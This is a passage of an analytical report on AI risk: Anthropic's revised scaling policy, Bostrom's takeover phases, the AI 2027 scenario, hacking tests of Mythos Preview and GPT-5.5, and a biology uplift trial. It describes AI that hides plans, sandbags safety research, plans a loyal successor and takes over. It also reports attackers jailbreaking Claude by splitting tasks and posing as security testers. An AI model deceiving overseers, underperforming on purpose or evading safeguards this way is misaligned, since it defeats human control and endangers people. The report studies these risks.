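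This ended the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving a highly capable model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all the competitors close to having one have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither condition is met if a competitor with weak safety measures is close to having such a model. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

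Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the pledge among his complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei responded with his own list of costly precautions, including very strict filtering of biology requests and the delay of Mythos. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company may achieve little. But the new commitment lapses in a close race, when commercial pressure is strongest, and outsiders can no longer tell in advance when Anthropic would stop.

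Anthropic slowed down in November 2026. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both accounts show that Anthropic was willing to accept a delay, but the delay was voluntary and is weak evidence of what the company would do under greater pressure.

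Version 3.0 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant additional risks. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding. One goal was to develop an in-house method that could match all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

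The safety levels survive only as names for protections that already exist, such as ASL-3. Anthropic decided that fixed lists of controls for future levels were too rigid, so it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. Bowman's later periods therefore no longer have ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards to refer to. Version 3.4 has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Main threat | What a developer should be able to argue |
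|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Misuse by individuals and small teams | Access to the model, or theft of its weights, will not make these people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Misuse by well-resourced teams | The same, even for attackers with much more money and skill |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Sabotage, at first mainly inside AI companies | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
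| Automated research in key fields | Misuse by states and insiders, and misalignment | Neither these people nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

These thresholds have no fixed order, so they resemble stages less than the original levels did. The misalignment threshold also depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access.

### Known and novel weapons

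Anthropic calls the abilities behind the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help for people with roughly an undergraduate education in science or engineering. CB-2 originally covered significant help for threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since Anthropic rewrote the definition in May 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to creating a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could create one from start to finish without recruiting any of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists.

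In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This sounds close to the original definition of CB-2, which also required a more destructive weapon. The new definition may describe the danger better, but Anthropic adopted it only shortly before it had to decide whether a model met it.

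In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. In September, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had also reached the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. In an outside review of the evidence on another model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the judgement on novel weapons depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. These tests are hard to repeat for every model when releases come only weeks apart.

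### Which period late 2026 falls in

By Bowman's main criterion, late 2026 still falls in the first period. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5, whose research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5, was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Transformative AI would have to replace them and every other remote worker. The weapons thresholds also support placing late 2026 in the first period, since Anthropic placed even Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which roughly replaces CBRN-4.

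Some features of the second period have arrived early, however. Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Mathur reported that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Bowman expected the second period to begin gradually and somewhat ambiguously, so the present is probably best described as the end of the first period.

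This conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's assessments of its own models and on Bowman's strict definition of transformative AI. An AI system that could do nearly all AI research but could not replace an accountant would not meet the definition, even though it could set off the rapid improvement that he thought might end the second period.

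## AI 2027, a scenario in which the best systems stay inside the company

Ten years before Bowman's plan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided an AI takeover into four phases, all of which begin inside a single AI project.

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design but needs a lot of help from its programmers. The assumption is that people still do most of the work in this phase, so they have a fair chance of noticing and correcting a problem.

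The recursive self-improvement phase starts once the system is better at designing AI than its programmers. This sets off an intelligence explosion, and the system soon surpasses people at strategy, persuasion and hacking too. The explosion happens quickly only if the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

During covert preparation, the system works out a long-term plan and hides it. It might pretend to be cooperative, or less capable than it is, while it gathers resources. For this stage, Bostrom needs the stronger assumptions that the system's goals conflict with people's, that it expects people to stop it if they find out about the plan, and that they can't detect the deception.

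Overt implementation begins when the system no longer needs secrecy because nobody is strong enough to stop it. The system might then kill people directly or destroy their habitat through its own building projects.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, tells a story similar to Bostrom's, but it goes month by month and adds customers, competitors and spies. Bostrom gave no dates, and the public plays almost no part in his phases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent.

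### OpenBrain's models

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion paper to the scenario, defines an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means a company with AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The scenario gives most of OpenBrain's models a multiplier.

| Model | Date in the scenario | Who can use it | Research speed-up | Main threat |
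|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Late 2025 | The public | None given | None given |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | OpenBrain, then the public from early 2026 | 1.5 times, later 2 | Hacking and help with biological weapons |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | OpenBrain and a few officials | 3 times | Theft of the weights; ability to copy itself and evade detection |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | OpenBrain; a smaller version goes public in July | 4 times, then 10 by June | Deceiving its developers; biological weapons if the smaller version's weights leak |
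| Agent-4 | September 2027 | OpenBrain | About 50 times | Deliberate sabotage of safety research |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | OpenBrain, officials from December, the public in 2028 | None given | Takeover |

Agent-1 is the first model that is especially good at AI research. Training it to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and it knows enough to help terrorists design biological weapons. OpenBrain trains it to refuse requests for help with either, and releases it once other companies' public models have caught up with Agent-0. At this point, the scenario matches the early stage of the two-stage picture.

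OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Its safety team has found that the model might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself on them and avoid detection, although nobody knows whether it would try. Chinese agents still steal the model in February 2027, using an insider's credentials to copy its weights in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours.

Agent-3 can reason without writing its thoughts down, so people can no longer read them. OpenBrain's safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse, because Agent-3 will stay in-house, and concentrates on keeping it from developing the wrong goals. The model flatters its users, hides its failures and, at first, sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer with training, but the team can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

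Misuse becomes a threat again in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. An outside evaluator trains it further on data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. The public is safe only as long as the model resists jailbreaks and nobody steals its weights. AI 2027 now has OpenBrain facing both threats at once, from two versions of the same model.

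Agent-4 is the first model that knowingly works against OpenBrain. It plans to make the next model loyal to itself, and it doesn't try to escape because OpenBrain will let it design that model. It holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety tasks, which suggests it hadn't been trying its best. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press in October, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario has a separate ending for each decision.

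In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the company and then of senior officials. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028 after a safety case shows that it would refuse malicious requests. The safety case addresses misuse, but the system's real danger is misalignment. The release also comes after December 2027, when AI 2027 places the last plausible chance for people to keep control. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems arrange for a joint successor to replace them, officially to keep the peace. The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

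In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and train Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 could have managed by then. OpenBrain can accept the slower pace partly because the government has rival American projects shut down and most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. A chain of safer models leads to the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version to the public in May. The main threat in this ending is that a small group of people in charge of such a system could use it to seize power.

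### How a speed-up shortens a year

With Agent-2's multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in four months. The same progress takes about five weeks at Agent-3's later multiplier of 10, and about one week with Agent-4.

These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. If the two contributions are added together, the overall speed-up is half the multiplier plus one half. A multiplier of 3 then doubles the overall speed of AI progress, so a year of normal progress takes six months, rather than the four it would take if everything sped up threefold. A multiplier of 10 makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

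A multiplier also measures relative speed, not how much progress remains possible. AI 2027 gives the example of a field where the cost of training a given model normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into hard limits.

### Why the best model stays inside

OpenBrain's computing power is limited, and a chip that serves customers can't run research at the same time. Selling Agent-2 would bring in money, but using it for research triples the speed of algorithmic progress. In six months, OpenBrain makes 18 months of normal progress, a year more than it would have made without Agent-2, and gets a better model for the next round of research. Because OpenBrain is racing DeepCent and American competitors, this head start is worth more to it than the sales.

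In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add some practical reasons for not releasing Agent-2. It is still improving a lot with further training, so there is no obvious moment to turn it into a product, and safety testing before a release can take months. OpenBrain also gives danger as a reason for secrecy. Kokotajlo and Lifland find this perverse, because safety researchers worry about automated AI research mainly when it happens inside a company, too fast for people to keep up. Secrecy also lets OpenBrain avoid outside checks. It has promised to show its models to the British government's AI testers before deployment, but it counts only external use as deployment, so the testers never see Agent-2 or Agent-3 in time.

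The gap between public and internal systems would widen even if the delay before release stayed the same. Suppose OpenBrain always releases a model three months after starting to use it internally. Without AI help, the public is three months of algorithmic progress behind. At a multiplier of 3, it is behind by what would have taken nine months without AI help, and at 10, by what would have taken two and a half years.

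Competition limits how long a company can keep its best model to itself. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases a model whenever its rivals' products get too close. Agent-3-mini is a good compromise because it costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3, which leaves more chips for research. But OpenBrain also has to fund those chips, and in 2026 it spends $40 billion on computing against revenue of $35 billion. A company can withhold its best model only while investors are patient or its second-best model still sells, and with a competitor one month behind, that model might not sell for long.

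### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The companion forecast describes the final period using four milestones, defined by what an AI system can do regardless of who can use it.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the race ending | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder | March 2027 | 5 |
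| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The full definition of a superhuman coder requires that a company be able to run 30 agents for every human researcher with 5% of its computing power, and that each agent finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Agent-3 is the story's superhuman coder. A superhuman researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. A superintelligent researcher surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person surpasses the median one.

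Kokotajlo and Lifland dated each milestone by first estimating how long people would need to reach it from the previous one without AI help or more computing power. They then simulated how much AI would shorten that time. They estimate that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take about four years of human work, with a 15% chance that no further work is necessary. As the multiplier on research speed rises from 5 towards 25, those four years shrink to about four months.

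The later steps are much less certain. AI 2027 gives a rough guess of 95 years for people alone to get from a superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario's month-by-month timeline is one possibility within that range.

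### Objections and replies

The multipliers for the later milestones are the most doubtful part. AI researchers have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips, and thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. *When Decades Become Days*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes one way to reach a speed-up of 2,500 times. AI researchers would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would otherwise waste half the experiments, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. These gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

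AI 2027 allows for this bottleneck. It assumes that a superhuman coder makes the coding in a research project about 100 times faster, but expects research as a whole to go only five times faster. Even that may seem high, because if coding takes up half of a project's time, making it instant only doubles the speed. AI 2027 attributes part of the remaining gain to better use of chips, since a company would no longer need to switch them between projects while each team wrote its code. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, but a shortage of chips limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to about 50 times.

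Both sides accept that chips limit the speed-up but disagree about how much. The forecast has little hard evidence behind its numbers. Its multiplier of 25 rests mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations, and in December 2025 its authors added a warning that the forecast depends heavily on intuition. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are even further from anything observed.

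Other critics attacked the timelines model, which predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. It starts from METR's "time horizon", the longest task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. The scenario assumes that the doublings will keep getting faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into 40 months. The assumed speedup can therefore determine the predicted date almost regardless of how good today's systems are.

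The authors conceded some points, and Lifland revised the model within weeks, as AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records. An update in July 2025 made the model's median a year and a half later, and the authors also corrected a graph that had shown the wrong curve. In December 2025, they replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because they now expect less help from AI before that point.

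Early in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts again, partly because, according to the AI Futures Project, they now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding, which depends much less on the assumption that doublings keep getting faster. All three methods now give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people built all three.

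OpenBrain's long lead has held up worst. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to speak of a leader, since different companies were ahead at different things. A short lead makes it more expensive for a company to keep its best models inside. It also makes a pause like the one in the slowdown ending harder, since OpenBrain has its rivals' chips to fall back on and a real company would not.

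In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland gave a more general defence. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific story is useful even if that story is unlikely. This is fair, as long as readers treat the single leading company as a detail that could easily be different.

### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated from the scenario's quantitative predictions that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

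Individual predictions varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The time horizon for coding was on schedule by one version of the authors' model, but had grown at only two-thirds of the pace shown in the faulty graph.

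The research speed-up, which drives the whole scenario, was well behind the forecast. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. At the end of 2025, the speed-up was about what the project had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. The scenario had depicted a multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026.

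At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project shifted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. By August 2026, progress had moved closer to the scenario's pace, reaching about 70–90% of it by the project's estimate. One of the scenario's authors had also noted in a discussion on Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the predictions than before. The project was assessing its own work, but it had published the predictions in advance and reported the unfavorable results along with the favorable ones.

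Even a slower takeoff would be fast, and Larsen wants to slow it deliberately. In a July 2026 report, he and his co-authors called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. They want superintelligence to take perhaps a decade to develop rather than a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, October 2026 corresponds to a date between late April and mid-August 2026 in the story, when Agent-1 is on sale and Agent-2 is still months away. Most of the changes the scenario describes by that point have happened in reality. Agents have become useful for programming, developers have added safeguards against biological misuse, and AI companies use their own models heavily to build the next ones.

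Companies have begun keeping their best models internal earlier than in the scenario, but only in part. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and some other models were still unreleased late in the year. But Anthropic let its cybersecurity partners use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenBrain in the scenario shows Agent-2 only to officials. Companies also still sell models close to their best.

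The later transitions have not happened. Anthropic's July assessment of Claude Opus 5 gives no sign of a superhuman AI researcher. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Nobody has publicly reported that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American model, or that a model has secretly tried to make its successor loyal to itself.

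In both Bostrom's phases and AI 2027, the dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win. OpenAI's agents, however, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, long before they were that strong, and people found out within days. Harmful behaviour therefore came earlier than in AI 2027 and from less capable systems, but it was also much easier to notice than anything Agent-4 does.

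## Misuse of public models, and the choice to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself mainly because the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking that the company feared what some customers would do with it. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability.

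Anthropic and OpenAI were both responding to misuse, the threat associated with public systems in the two-stage picture. Anthropic limited who could use its model, while OpenAI let everyone use its model but limited what most people could do with it.

### How well the two models could hack

Many cyberattacks rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and wrote many of the exploits, without human guidance.

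Anthropic also tested whether the model could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the real browser's defences.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a comparable challenge. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model could search widely used, well-defended programs for days at a time and found promising flaws. But it never produced a complete working exploit by itself, mainly because it was poor at judging which flaws were worth pursuing.

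Each company tested only its own model, and used different tests, so these results don't show which model was better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave both models the same task, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

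The model begins with access to the network and instructions to attack it. It has to find weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, careless settings and reused passwords, and move from one machine to the next. Older tests mostly measured one skill at a time, but a real attack requires combining many skills and keeping track of a plan. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. At the price Anthropic set for its partners, that many would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model wrote.

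The institute published results for Mythos Preview in April and for a newer version of it in May:

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack. It averaged 22 steps over its first ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results and points out that a later version of the same model can be substantially more capable. Only the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, and it did so in three of ten attempts.

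With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between six successes and three. The two models were also close on the institute's expert-level tests of single skills, with success rates of 73% for Mythos Preview and about 67% for GPT-5.5. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) used the institute's work to support the title claim of *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. He added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if the user gave it more help.

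The simulated network was an easy target, however, because it had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The companies' own results also differ most on well-defended software. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine, while GPT-5.5 had not completed an exploit of that kind. If that difference is real, Anthropic had more reason for caution than the results on the simulated network suggest.

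### Why the companies made different decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. None of the policy's thresholds is specifically about hacking, and Anthropic said it did not base the decision on the policy. The company reasoned that the same skills help people repair software and attack it, and that other developers would soon have models with these skills. It wanted the people who maintain important software to use the model first.

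Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because a defender often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A public version would have to block many of the same requests, and Anthropic did not yet trust its tools to do that. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* claimed that, as far as the company knew, no other AI developer had strong enough safeguards either.

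OpenAI thought its safeguards were sufficient. It rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", the highest on its scale. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 fell short of that level mainly because it failed to complete such exploits.

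OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests and added two checks. A fast program identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower AI model then examines the answers and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI can also suspend suspicious accounts. It reserved some of the most sensitive uses, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities, for people it had vetted. The AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI strengthened them, but the institute could not fully verify the final version.

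Shakeel Hashim objected to this in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). His complaint was that the public had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 wasn't dangerous, though he did not claim that it was. Nothing would have stopped Anthropic from making the same choice, and Hashim thought that no AI company should have the final say on releasing such a model. Withholding a model protects the public only if the developer can control who uses it, and Hashim pointed to a recent leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security might not be good enough to contain dangerous capabilities.

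Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Anthropic stood to gain from its model's reputation, but the British tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. The programmer Simon Willison, who could not use the model because he was not one of the partners, found the risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

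The companies' approaches soon became more alike. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some legitimate work also goes to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic chose to be cautious at first. Anthropic gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

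In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives customers a smaller model than the one it keeps for itself, whereas Anthropic gives customers the same model it uses internally, but with restrictions. When a company restricts a model this way, the labels "public" and "internal" don't refer to separate models, because what a model can do depends on who is using it.

### Misuse that has already happened

Attackers were using public models well before April 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and banned the accounts involved.

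People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They got around its safety training by dividing the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm testing defences. Claude explored the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it.

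Outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. The company had not published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account or look for the same attackers. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and some researchers thought AI had sped up the work much as earlier automated tools had. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic also corrected its first account, which had greatly overstated how fast Claude sent requests.

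The 80–90% estimate measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. An attacker who chooses the targets and approves each break-in still makes most of the decisions, even if an agent carries out thousands of routine steps. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a public model can save skilled attackers a lot of labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace them.

This differs somewhat from the usual explanation of why misuse comes first, which is that AI supplies expertise the attacker lacks. State hackers already have expertise. Two cases Anthropic had described in August 2025 fit that explanation better. In one, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In the other, someone used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals. This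 person seemed unable to write the difficult parts without AI.

Later models may help inexperienced attackers more. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that it gave novices and moderately skilled hackers significant help. The model was still limited in areas such as operational security, which includes avoiding detection.

Anthropic could detect these attackers because they used Claude on the company's servers. Its reports contain little information about criminals who use other companies' models, and nobody has comparable data on people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The known cases are therefore better evidence that misuse happens than of how common it is.

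### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are the other main concern about public models, but the evidence that novices benefit is much weaker there. In the most direct test, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus.

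In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without it. The trial found no evidence that AI made novices more likely to complete the sequence, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The results for individual tasks are more informative, because many participants succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. The researchers used these results to estimate that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, which is a small benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the likelihood of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it.

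Even a small benefit could matter in a long project. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The completion figures show no such increase, though nine successes in the whole trial are too few to rule one out.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it did not test models released in 2026. Its estimate also cannot simply be scaled up along with newer models' test scores, because models already did very well on written biology tests in 2025 without giving novices a clear advantage at the laboratory bench. Novices may have trouble asking the right questions, noticing a wrong answer or carrying out a correct instruction by hand.

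The 2026 evidence is mixed for much the same reason. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that a late test version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its written biology tests. The model's results on practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse requests.

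It is still unclear how much a 2026 model would help a novice in a laboratory. A new trial with current models could reduce the uncertainty, but it would take months, and developers release new models faster than that. A trial of novices also provides little evidence about the skilled teams covered by Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, who need less help with laboratory technique.

### How much time withholding buys

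Withholding a model prevents misuse of that model, but other developers may soon release one just as capable. If its weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models overall. The UK institute puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer.

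Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four months, one of similar ability would appear in early August, and if they lag by seven months, one would appear in early November. These dates are rough, because the lag estimates are based on past models and Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. An open-weight model might also match Mythos Preview's test scores before it could match its performance in a real attack.

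Public models of this kind arrived before the four to seven months had passed, though. GPT-5.5 was available after 16 days, and Fable 5 after nine weeks. Both had safeguards, so withholding Mythos Preview protected longest against people who could not get past them. After 23 April, withholding it denied attackers who could get past the safeguards only the capabilities that GPT-5.5 lacked.

Withholding Mythos Preview might also delay open-weight models, because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice known as distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in April that the United States had evidence of distillation on an industrial scale in China. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public removed one possible source of training data. But GPT-5.5 was still available, and Anthropic later released Fable 5, though with a safeguard that redirects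 some requests aimed at distillation.

A few months help most if defenders can repair the software before the model's abilities spread. By the time of the announcement, many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The makers of the affected software had fixed some of the most serious flaws, but many others had not been fixed. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on as many of the repairs as it could disclose.

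A software fix protects only those who install it. Once published, it can also help attackers find the flaw in computers that still run the old version. Axios reported that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. If attackers have a model like that, a hospital that takes a month to install an update is exposed for nearly the whole month. The extra time gained by withholding the model therefore helps a large software company much more than an organisation with one overworked technician.

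The extra months probably help less against biological weapons. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing a new vaccine or a better system for screening orders of genetic material usually takes much longer. Withholding a model that can supply dangerous biological knowledge for half a year may delay an attack without leaving people much better prepared for it.

### The case for giving defenders wide access

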